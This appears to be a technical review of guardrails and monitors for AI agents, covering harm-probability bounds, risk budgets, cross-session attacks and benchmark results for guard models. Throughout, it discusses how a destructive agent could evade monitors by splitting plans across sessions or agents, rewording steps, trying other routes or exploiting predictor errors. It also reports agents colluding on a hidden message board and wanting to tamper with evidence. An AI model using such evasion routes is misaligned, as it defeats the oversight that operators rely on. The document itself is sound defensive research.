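| Shorten the retention period | 2.0% | 1.3% | 60% | 60% |
| Get permission to delete anything | 16.7% | 10.1% | 60% | 60% |

With the lowest $\alpha$, the destructive goal counts from the first step, so the guardrail blocks the agent even from listing the backups. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the goal enters the set only at the second step, and the guardrail intervenes one action earlier than averaging would. But the guarantee, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is then empty. It requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.001\delta$, so $\delta$ would have to be more than 10, and the probability bound is already trivial at $\delta = 1$.

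In a million jobs, with 1,000 destructive agents and 999,000 honest ones, the guardrail stops more destructive agents at the expense of stopping many more honest ones. With averaging, it refuses the request for deletion rights from 120 destructive agents and about 600 honest ones. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it stops 300 destructive agents and about 15,000 honest ones when they try to shorten the retention period after listing the backups. With the lowest $\alpha$, it stops every agent at its first action.

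An honest agent could eventually clear itself, because the destructive goal leaves the set once the evidence has made it about 20 times less likely. At the rates in the earlier backup example, this would take roughly 70 steps on average. The agent's proposals would count as evidence even if the guardrail refused them, although the storage would remain untidied in the meantime. But 39 steps of ordinary tidying would not help remove the goal of tidying until step 40 and then destroying the backups.

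Much of this caution comes from assuming that an agent with the destructive goal has a 60% chance of causing harm whatever it proposes. A predictor that accounts for later checks could give a lower figure for early steps. If the guardrail would almost certainly refuse deletion rights later, even a destructive agent might have only a 2% chance of causing harm after listing the backups. The guardrail could then allow the listing under any $\alpha$ and refuse only steps that would leave later checks too weak to prevent the loss. Early decisions then depend on how well the predictor can forecast the guardrail's later ones.

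### Averaging or the worst credible case

The average over possible goals is the better estimate if the prior is accurate, because it matches how often harm would follow among agents with the same record. The highest credible estimate is an upper bound, and it treats a goal just above the cut-off the same as one that is almost certain. With a cut-off of $\alpha = 0.01$, raising the destructive goal's probability from 0.9% to 1.1% raises the estimate of harm from 0.1% to 60%.

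But the average depends on a prior that nobody knows accurately. If one job in 10,000 hid the destructive goal instead of one in 1,000, the averaged harm after all three steps would fall from 10.1% to about 1.3%, and the guardrail would grant the deletion rights. The highest estimate with $\alpha$ just below 0.00005 would be 60% under either prior. The worst-case rule is therefore most useful for irreversible harms that are too rare for anyone to estimate the prior from past cases.

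In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues estimate harm by averaging over the possibilities. They argue that if the evidence supports the existence of a hidden strategic actor, an honest predictor must include that possibility and raise its estimate of harm accordingly.

Their guardrail compares risks in log-odds, so it is more sensitive to rare harms than a fixed limit on probability would be. With the earlier figures for what happens after a refusal, allowing the three steps in the storage account would raise the log-odds of harm by about 0.7, 1.9 and 2.5. A guardrail that refused any increase of 1.5 or more would stop the change to the retention period, even though the averaged probability of harm at that point is only 1.3%.

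### If the true theory has no prior probability

Every bound in the 2024 paper requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. Its appendix gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which an observer watches a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 90%, five more heads than tails make the first theory 59,049 times as probable as the second, and five more tails than heads do the reverse. With a fair coin, heads and tails each take a large lead infinitely many times, so the observer keeps switching from near certainty in one false theory to near certainty in the other.

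Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for independent data. If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory, and these can stand in for it. But a theory can predict an agent's actions very well and still be wrong about the harm. If an agent's goal is to tidy until step 40 and then destroy the backups, and the list omits that goal, honest tidying fits the first 39 steps perfectly and predicts almost no harm.

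Another reply is to make the set of theories so broad that it must include the truth. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a prior of about $2^{-L}$ for a hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to write down. A set built this way would include the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one that people could assemble from existing ideas. The 2026 paper allows theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which would cover every known scientific model.

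Considering a broader range of theories can make the guarantee lead to more refusals. A true theory that takes 100 bits to write down would have a prior of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so a 95% guarantee would need $\alpha$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. The credible set could then include a huge number of strange theories that the data have not yet ruled out, and just one that predicts disaster is enough to cause a refusal. A short list of goals avoids this problem but may omit the true goal.

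Goal hypotheses must also give accurate probabilities for the agent's actions, because the theorem assumes that the true theory is the exact distribution behind the observations. "The agent wants to destroy the data" is only a rough description until it specifies how often such an agent lists the backups. If those figures are wrong, the hypotheses include the true goal but not the true theory.

### Posteriors that nobody can compute exactly

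The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which can't be computed for something as complicated as an AI agent in a company's systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate them, so that the guardrail can get each estimate quickly. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* notes that such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power, even when data is limited. He hopes that safety would then improve as computing power grows.

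Finding the credible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, because each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail has to search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. Full theories of the world would also be too large to search through. The 2024 paper suggests using partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong before they do something risky. A goal hypothesis is a partial explanation, but the paper leaves bounds for partial explanations as an open problem.

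Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose a destructive agent takes steps that give no evidence either way, but the predictor underestimates the destructive goal's likelihood ratio by 10% at each step. After 29 such steps, the goal's probability would fall from 0.001 to below 0.00005, and the goal would drop out of the set. The theorem does not cover this case, because the predictor's mistakes would cause the fall, rather than bad luck in the data.

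A capable agent might look for such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their 2026 paper, whose guarantees do not cover such attacks, recommends wider safety margins where the estimate may be inaccurate and refusal where the uncertainty is large. Margins help against random error, but an agent that searches for underestimates will find the actions where the margin is too small. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor with other kinds of controls partly independent of it. In the storage account, the company could keep one backup that no agent has permission to change, which would protect the data even if the predictor underestimated the risk.

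### What caution costs

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial definition of danger based on what programs do, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without ever blocking a harmless one. A guardrail that misses nothing dangerous must therefore refuse something harmless. The proof does not show how many harmless actions it would refuse, and whether anyone will use the guardrail depends on that number.

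A 2021 forum discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, examined this cost for a closely related method by Cohen and co-authors. Their system learns to imitate a person and asks that person for help when plausible models of them disagree. One commenter described a case with $N$ equally likely hypotheses and $N$ decisions, where exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest at each decision. The dissenting hypothesis is wrong at all but one decision, where all the others recommend a catastrophe. The system can't tell in advance which decision that is, so to be safe it has to ask for help all $N$ times. The number of requests therefore grows in proportion to the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior probability.

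The paper's author agreed that the method could do no better in such a case, and that the bound in the paper was worse, but thought the case unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses, in the author's view, would soon make a mistake about something ordinary and lose their influence, leaving those that predict well until a chosen moment. Another commenter sketched a method whose requests for help would depend mainly on the ratio of the total prior of such malign hypotheses to the prior of the true one. A commenter who accepted this calculation for simple cases thought the ratio could be $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method unusable.

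That worry applies to predictors that consider every possible program. In the storage account example, with only two goals and an honest agent, the ratio is about 0.001. The monitored agent could still have many possible goals that differ only in when it would turn destructive, and these are hard to rule out for the same reason.

To limit overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent. A guardrail could also ask a person before refusing, and the answer would be further evidence about the agent's goal. This is practical only if the guardrail rarely needs to ask and waiting for an answer is safe. Commenters in the 2021 discussion raised the possibility that many systems would stop and wait for people at the same moment, which could cause damage even if it would be harmless for a single agent to wait.

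## Setting limits for a whole sequence of actions

An agent on a long job may need a guardrail's permission hundreds of times. Suppose the probability of harm starts at 0.001 and every action the guardrail allows adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. One action raises the probability only to about 0.00105, which almost any limit would allow. If the effects add up, 100 actions add 5 to the log-odds and raise the probability to about 0.13.

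The combined effect of several actions is not always the sum of their separate effects. Shortening the same retention period twice does little more than shortening it once, whereas expired backups and account-wide deletion rights are much more dangerous together than separately. Designers can therefore limit the total effect by limiting each action only if they know how the effects combine.

### Two thresholds for Scientist AI

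In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set one threshold for a single answer from the predictor and another for the whole deployment. The threshold for a single answer is called $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ that defined the credible set. Before the predictor $Q$ releases an answer, the guardrail calculates

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{release})) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{abstain}))$$

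Here $c$ is the context, and logit means log-odds. The system withholds the answer if the difference is $\alpha$ or more. Both terms assume that the system treats every other query the same way.

The threshold for the whole deployment, $A_{\text{safe}}$, is a limit on

$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid do(\text{guard every answer})) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid do(\text{always abstain}))$$

where $P$ is the ideal posterior that the predictor learns to approximate. A predictor that underestimates harm could therefore satisfy $\alpha$ on every query, by its own estimates, and still exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$.

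Even an ideal predictor could exceed the limit for the whole deployment, $A_{\text{safe}}$, because many individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The designers must therefore check separately that the deployment stays within this limit, or assume that it does. To derive this from the limit on single answers, $\alpha$, they would need a rule for how the effects combine. If the effects never do more than add up, and the system releases at most 100 answers, an $\alpha$ of $A_{\text{safe}}/100$ is enough. With $A_{\text{safe}}$ at 1, $\alpha$ would be 0.01, and the probability of harm could rise from 0.001 to at most about 0.0027. For 10,000 answers, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0001, which is probably much smaller than the errors in the estimates.

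### From answers to another agent's actions

The paper defines both thresholds for the predictor's own outputs. Its example of a mental-health chatbot is closer to the case of a monitored agent, because another system writes the replies and the predictor only judges them. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of some number of initially healthy users. Causing it would probably take long, gradual influence, in which each accepted reply leaves a user slightly more vulnerable.

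A guardrail that limits only single replies could allow such gradual influence even if its predictor is accurate. Suppose the chatbot sends 100 replies to each of 100 users, and each reply adds 0.05 to the log-odds that its reader will come to harm. Each user's risk then rises from 0.001 to about 0.13. If the harmful event is at least ten users coming to harm, and the users' outcomes are independent, its probability is about 85%. Yet withholding any one reply would lower the log-odds of that event by only about 0.003, so a guardrail with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 would allow all 10,000 replies.

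The two comparisons apply fairly directly to a monitored agent. Allowing an action corresponds to releasing an answer, refusing it corresponds to abstaining, and keeping the agent from acting at all corresponds to always abstaining. The paper's safety theorem does not apply, because it concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, and the monitored agent was trained differently and may have been rewarded for outcomes.

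Another difference is that the paper assumes nothing happens when the predictor withholds an answer, whereas an agent usually carries on after being refused.

### When the agent can take another route

Suppose the destructive agent in the storage account asks for account-wide deletion rights, and the probability of harm is 0.10 if the guardrail grants them. If the guardrail denies the request, the agent can ask for rights to one folder at a time, which would work nearly as well, so the probability of harm is still 0.09. If the company stops the agent, the probability falls to 0.001.

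Allowing the request raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.12 compared with refusing it, and by about 4.7 compared with stopping the agent. A guardrail that compared allowing only with refusing would let the request through, because refusing this one step barely reduces the risk of harm. It would allow access to each folder for the same reason. The more alternatives an agent has, the less any one step appears to matter, so the guardrail would refuse the most resourceful agents least often.

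The guardrail therefore also has to compare letting the agent continue with stopping it. The baseline should be the risk at the start of the job. Otherwise, harm that the agent's earlier actions have already made likely would count on both sides and cancel out. For example, if the agent has shortened the retention period, the backups will keep expiring after it stops. The figure of 0.001 assumes that somebody also restores the old setting.

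Agents do look for other routes when one is blocked. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent compiling public data on medical spending in Australia. When the Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that the system should have treated this pattern as a red flag. A second attempt may be only weak evidence of a hidden goal, because honest agents also work around commands that fail. But it is direct evidence that refusing single steps will not stop this agent, whatever its goal is.

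Five out of six agents that take the three steps in the storage account are honest, and stopping an honest agent disrupts legitimate work. A company might therefore pause the agent, check with whoever set the task, and end the job only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

### Spending a risk budget

A cumulative budget limits the total directly. In the storage account example, allowing the three steps instead of refusing them raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.7, 1.9 and 2.5. A limit of 3 on each action would allow all three steps, while a budget of 3 for the whole job would allow the first two, which use up 2.6, and block the deletion rights. Bengio and colleagues mention such budgets as one way to divide $A_{\text{safe}}$ among many releases, but leave the details to future work.

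Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a budget of this kind and tested it on agents under attack. Their system gives each step a risk score, based partly on fixed rules about tools, secrets and outside addresses and partly on a language model's judgement. Before a step runs, the system samples several possible outcomes, averages the scores of the riskiest ones and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the average exceeds that budget, the system discards the step and has the agent try something else. After about three failed attempts, it gives a standard safe response and ends the job.

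With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 48% of the time against the full system and 81% of the time without the budget. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed about 95% of tasks with or without the budget. Averaging over all outcomes instead of only the worst ones raised the attack success rate to 78%, because the many harmless outcomes offset the few serious ones.

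When the system rejects a step, it returns to its earlier state, including the budget. Rejected attempts therefore don't reduce the budget, so a determined agent can try several times to find a step that passes. Deducting rejected attempts from the budget would discourage this, but it would also penalise honest agents when the guardrail wrongly rejects a step.

A budget suits short jobs better than long ones. Suppose an honest agent's steps have no real effect on the risk, but the predictor overestimates the effect of half of them by 0.02 and underestimates the rest by the same amount. If the budget counts only increases, each step uses up 0.01 on average, and a budget of 3 runs out after about 300 steps. Pan and colleagues likewise found that small budgets can reject too many harmless steps. A larger budget for longer jobs would help honest agents, but it would also give a destructive agent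 a reason to make its job look long.

A budget is also weaker when the agent could replace each step with another. If each step adds only 0.12 for that reason, a budget of 3 allows 25 of them. If each step instead added the full difference between continuing and stopping, the budget would be too strict, because it would count the same future danger again at every step. That comparison makes more sense as a separate test with its own limit.

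### Tightening the limit and reviewing the record

A guardrail could instead become stricter as suspicion grows. To some extent this happens automatically, because a predictor that uses the whole trajectory raises its estimate of harm as evidence of a dangerous goal builds up. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that combines the risk in the record so far with the immediate hazard of the next action, so late in a trajectory it may block an action that it would have allowed at the start.

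Lowering the limit as well uses the same evidence twice. This can be worthwhile if the predictor tends to underestimate harm. Suppose the limit falls from 5% to 1% once the destructive goal is more than 1% likely. The guardrail would then refuse the change to the retention period, which has a 1.3% probability of harm, instead of allowing it and refusing the later request for deletion rights. As with the credible set, it would also stop about 15,000 honest agents in a million jobs instead of 600.

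Suspicion can also fall, so an honest agent can regain its freedom after a run of reassuring steps, whereas a used-up budget does not recover. But a limit that tightens with suspicion gives no protection against an agent that behaves exactly as an honest one would. It also does little about an honest agent that slowly makes an account more fragile without looking suspicious, though a budget can catch this.

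Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs, then set the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. This keeps long honest jobs from triggering alarms merely because they are long. If the developer wants to be 95% confident of interrupting at most 1% of good runs, the method needs at least 299 recorded successful runs. With fewer, it never raises an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, so a threshold based on 20-step jobs may be wrong for 2,000-step jobs.

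Reviewing the whole record can reveal combinations of actions that no running total would, such as an early inventory of backups that makes sense only after a much later request. The reviewer can also test hypotheses about the agent's goals that nobody had considered when the steps took place. However, the amount of reading grows quickly with the length of the record. Rereading a 1,000-step record after every step means reading about 500,000 steps. Reviewing it after every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but the agent can then act between reviews.

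Those gaps may be too long. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) marks a "harm window" in each record, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would disrupt a job in which nothing had yet gone wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late. When a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the median window was 10 messages. For prompt injection it was 2, so a review every 50 steps would usually miss the window.

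A review also has to lead to action. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system detected an agent's unauthorised access to an outside service after about 15 minutes, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* from Mediafax. A person began examining the case three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

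### Fallbacks that keep recovery possible

Control engineers have long used safety filters, which replace a dangerous command with a safe one instead of just blocking it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply this idea to language-model agents. They point out that refusing to steer a car towards safety can cause the crash the guardrail is meant to prevent.

Their filter needs a measure of the distance to failure, such as how far a bank balance is above the owner's monthly living costs. For a state $z$, the safety value is

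$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance to failure at time $t$ and $\pi$ is a policy. It shows how close to failure the system would come if every action from now on aimed only at safety. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter lets the agent do as it likes as long as recovery remains possible, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback policy that it has learned for this purpose.

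In the storage account, the distance to failure could be the number of recoverable copies of each important file. The agent could then delete duplicates freely, but whatever its goal was, the filter would replace any action that endangered the last copy, perhaps with one that made a new backup first. This also removes much of the problem of replaceable steps, because any sequence of actions that loses a file has to endanger its last copy.

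Such a filter hardly hinders a long honest job, since the number of earlier steps does not matter, but it is hard to build. Pandya and colleagues trained theirs in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, where a program can measure failure. A company can count copies of a file, but it would struggle to measure how close an agent is to leaking confidential information, and no fallback can undo a leak.

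Safe alternatives may also change what agents try to do. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded tasks at a critical decision and had models choose the next action. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases when there was no safe way to fulfil the request, but in only 5% to 7% when there was one. A refusal that offers another way to finish the job may therefore prevent more harm than a refusal alone, at least if the agent has no hidden goal.

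### Where one sequence ends

All of these limits depend on what counts as one sequence. A single job may span several sessions, each with its own conversation, and a long session may exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. If a budget of 1 resets with each session, an agent that spreads its work over ten sessions can add 10 to the log-odds, which would raise a risk of 0.1% to about 96%.

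*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an attack in which the first session lists files, the second reads a configuration, the third summarises passwords and the fourth sends out a "report". To test monitors on such attacks, Azarafrooz built 26 scenarios and had a language model reword the sessions that looked harmful by themselves, keeping details such as file names and web addresses. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the scenarios in three ways.

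| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught before rewording | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on difficult harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 most informative fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row is partly due to the rewording, which was designed to get past that monitor. A monitor that read the full logs did no better, even though they fit easily into the model's context window. Selecting the important fragments helped more than showing the monitor more of the log. The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models.

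Files can link sessions that share no conversation. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that copies a malicious instruction from a note into its memory, where the instruction remains after somebody removes the note. In the storage account, the instruction might be to keep backups for only one day. Weeks later, an agent would follow it in a new session, and in that session's record it would look like the company's own preference. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) finds that ordinary files, settings and cached data can carry harmful effects into later sessions in the same way. A monitor therefore needs to know in which session an agent wrote each file and what the agent had read before writing it.

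Several agents can also divide a plan among themselves. If three agents each take one of the steps in the storage account, the probability of the destructive goal is 0.2% for the agent that lists the backups and 1.0% for each of the others. If they are following a shared plan, and the prior probability that it was destructive is 0.001, the three steps together raise that probability to 16.7%. But before combining steps this way, a monitor needs evidence that the agents are working together, such as messages or shared files. Among 100 honest tidying agents, each with a 5% chance of shortening a retention period, at least one will almost certainly do so, and combining the most suspicious steps from unrelated agents could make honest work look like a destructive plan.

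Even the developer may not know which agents are connected. OpenAI says it intends to isolate most of its agents from one another in training and testing, though it lets some delegate work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face breach, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a new agent as its computing budget ran low. Stopping the first agent at that point would not have stopped the plan.

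It may be safer to define a sequence by what needs protection than by who acts. For the storage account, the record would include every action that affected the company's data or backups, regardless of agent or session. A budget shared by these agents would catch a plan divided among them, but honest agents would also use it up faster. When the agents belong to different companies, as Arora notes, it may be that no company can see the whole sequence.

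### Keeping the records

A monitor can detect a slow plan only if it keeps records for long enough. According to Mediafax, the Medicare incident happened on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have found the incident in them.

A complete archive of an agent's trajectories would contain whatever the agent read, which may include private messages, medical details and passwords. The company's reviewers and anyone who broke into the archive could see this information. Many of the people it describes will never have used the agent or known that it was handling their data. The archive could also be very large. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

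Keeping only selected fragments, as Azarafrooz's most successful monitor did, would reduce the personal data in storage, although the most informative fragments may also be the most sensitive. A company could also keep a plain list of which agent changed which setting and when, and delete the contents of files and messages sooner. In the storage account, that list would include all three suspicious steps but not whether the agent had read that an archive was in use, which may distinguish a mistake from sabotage.

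The most private option is to store only running totals, such as the log-odds of each goal and the amount of the budget already used. These are enough to enforce a budget but not to update the probabilities correctly, because the likelihood of the next action depends on what the agent did and saw before. They are also no use for testing a goal hypothesis that was missing from the original list.

The agents must not be able to change the records the company keeps. Satter and Seetharaman report for Reuters that one in five of the agents examined in the independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach had "expressed clear interest" in manipulating evidence.

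## How well current monitors judge and forecast whole sequences

Limits on whole sequences work only if the harm predictor's estimates are roughly right. The monitors researchers tested in 2026 perform simpler tasks than the harm formula requires. Some read all or part of the record and label it safe or unsafe. Others forecast what a proposed action would lead to and reject it if the forecast is bad.

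### Harmful jobs divided into ordinary steps

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 test cases in which an agent reaches a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials or wiping a database, through requests that look like routine debugging or maintenance. In a typical case, the agent must fill in the missing part of a file, and the only content that works also causes the harm.

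The researchers gave the requests to four guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard saw the first request alone, then the first two together, and so on. The table shows how many cases each guard flagged. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | First four (longer cases only) | All steps |
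|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 16.2% |

The last column, for four steps, includes only the 1,296 cases with four or more steps, so its apparent drop does not mean that the extra steps made the guards perform worse.

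Llama Guard flagged five times as many cases after three steps as after one, which suggests that evidence does accumulate across steps. But even the best guard model missed nearly three quarters of the cases when given every step. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, despite having more than ten times as many parameters, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data is what limits performance.

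The guards received only the requests, not the commands the agent ran or their results, so a monitor with the full trajectory would have more information. Every case was harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. With no harmless cases, there is no false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out how much evidence a flag provides.

Feng and colleagues also had agents carry out the jobs. Claude Code, an agent program, did the harm in 73.6% of cases when it ran on the model Qwen3-Coder. In IFlow, another agent program, running on an older Qwen model, the share of harmful runs rose from 23% after the first step to 68% after the third, so most of the harm came after the first step. These figures come from a judge model that knew the attacker's objective, so they measure how the agents behaved, not how well a monitor would have done.

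### Labelling actions and whole records

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on the agent's actions. The guard can check an action before the agent takes it or review a finished trajectory.

A guard trained on ordinary examples may learn to treat payment tools as dangerous and refuse legitimate payments. To prevent this, the researchers generated artificial trajectories in groups of four. In one, the agent makes an unsafe choice at a known step. Two others are identical up to that step, but in one the agent refuses and in the other it finds a safe way to continue. In the fourth, the agent does a harmless task with the same tools. The guard can't identify the unsafe trajectory from the earlier steps or the tools alone, so it has to learn from the choice itself.

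StepGuard's instructions cover what the action is based on, whether it serves a legitimate goal of the user, what would happen if it ran, and whether those consequences belong to a legitimate job. Predicting harm requires answering much the same questions. But StepGuard outputs only a safe or unsafe label and a category for the source of the risk, without probabilities for the different explanations of the action.

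StepGuard and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, both averaged 83.0% accuracy on three collections of finished trajectories. On two collections of single actions, StepGuard averaged 84.8% and GPT-5.4 81.3%. Guards designed for chat averaged between 46.5% and 58.3% on the trajectories, little better than guessing. However, on a collection derived from openly malicious tasks, Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2% and StepGuard 73.8%. Adding 1,000 examples of explicit harmful intent to StepGuard's training closed that gap, which suggests that the two kinds of harm need separate training data.

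The false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle. StepGuard correctly labelled 86.4% of unsafe examples but only 78.4% of safe ones, so it was four times as likely to flag an unsafe example as a safe one, which makes a flag about 1.4 nats of evidence. If 1% of the examples were unsafe, fewer than 4% of the flags would be right. StepGuard performed similarly on 100 hand-checked records, correctly labelling 88% of the unsafe ones and 76% of the safe ones.

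Test collections contain many safe cases that look suspicious, so everyday work might trigger fewer alarms. Zheng and colleagues also had StepGuard supervise a working agent. On AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks with planted instructions, it cut the success rate of attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and less predictable, the success rate of attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

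The researchers sorted by hand all 575 errors that StepGuard made on the recorded examples. Of the 307 false alarms, 44% flagged harmless uses of sensitive tools. In 20% of the 268 misses, StepGuard failed to detect malicious intent, and in another 17.5% the harm built up over several steps. In the storage account, StepGuard could stop an honest agent for touching the backups and miss a destructive one whose purpose is clear only when its steps are considered together.

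StepGuard can sometimes distinguish a harmful purpose that appears in the record from the agent's own behaviour. In one case, a user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and added an instruction to claim that the company was under investigation for fraud. The agent ignored the instruction and published only the verified signal. StepGuard labelled the trajectory safe but still identified the malicious instruction as a source of risk.

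### Information missing from the verdict

A guard could miss an unsafe action because it doesn't register the relevant facts, or because it registers them but its verdict doesn't reflect them. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared guards' verdicts with their internal states, the long lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes text.

They distinguish harmful content, which can be recognised from the words, from unsafe tool use, which depends on context. For example, a user might ask an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The recipient and the amount are correct, but the user authorised only a check. This case is closer to the storage account example, where every command looks ordinary.

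To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers paired trajectories that had identical messages and final actions, but one left out part of the description of the tool the agent called. They measured how often a guard gave the unsafe trajectory the higher risk score, which would happen half the time by chance. All three guards scored at or below chance on these pairs, but were right more than 70% of the time on pairs that differed in harmful content.

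A weighted sum of one layer's internal activations, however, ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the signal was not just a reaction to missing text. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the end, where the model produces its verdict. The weights that worked for unsafe tool use had almost nothing in common with those for harmful content, so a guard that detects one well may detect the other poorly.

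Jiao and Anderson then built TACIT, a monitor that runs a language model over a trajectory and calculates a risk score from that model's internal states, not the monitored agent's. Across six collections of trajectories, TACIT's macro-F1 averaged 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best published guard. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories.

Most of that lead came from the training data. TACIT had trained on other records from the same six collections, while the published guards were used as released. Retraining the whole underlying model on the same data and using its ordinary verdicts gave a score of 84.2. When TACIT was tested on each collection after training only on the other five, its average fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the best guard.

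TACIT's score fell especially steeply on TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, from 86.5 with training on that collection to 48.3 without it. The models contain information about unsafe tool use, but a readout trained on other kinds of cases could not extract it. That is a serious limitation for a monitor of hidden goals, which will often face plans unlike those in its training data.

### Forecasting what an action leads to

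A predictive guardrail needs a world model, which predicts how an action would change the agent's surroundings. *SafePred* uses a language model as its world model. In one of its examples, an agent upgrades the computer's main installation of Python to get a project running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks other services that depend on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system.

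For each proposed action, the language model receives the task, the current screen, the agent's plan, a set of safety rules and up to seven recent steps. It describes the immediate change and the longer-term effect on the task, such as a permanent obstacle. It does not simulate each later step, because the designers consider long simulations unreliable. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a severity score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

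On WASP, a set of web tasks with planted instructions, SafePred raised a GPT-4o agent's compliance with the safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6% of tasks, and its task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current action, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% success. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the same agent's compliance from 87% to 99% and its success from 22% to 35%. The agent finished more tasks because SafePred's feedback also steered it back towards its assignment.

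These gains provide little evidence about distant consequences, because the paper classes every attack in WASP as a short-term risk. Its evidence on long-term risks comes from a part of OS-Harm that, judging by the percentages, has 44 tasks. The agent complied with the rules in 41 of them with no guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard, and all 44 with SafePred. The paper's claim that predictive guardrails are better at recognising long-term risks therefore rests on a difference of three tasks. The paper reports that the success rate on the long-term tasks rose from 22.7% to 35%, but its totals allow only 11 successes in 44 (25%), one more than with no guardrail.

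*SafePred* also assumes that the agent is not malicious. Its feedback explains which consequences led to the refusal. This helps an honest agent find a safer route, but it would also help a destructive agent find a route that the guardrail allows. When StepGuard blocks an action, it prompts the agent to reconsider without revealing StepGuard's reasoning.

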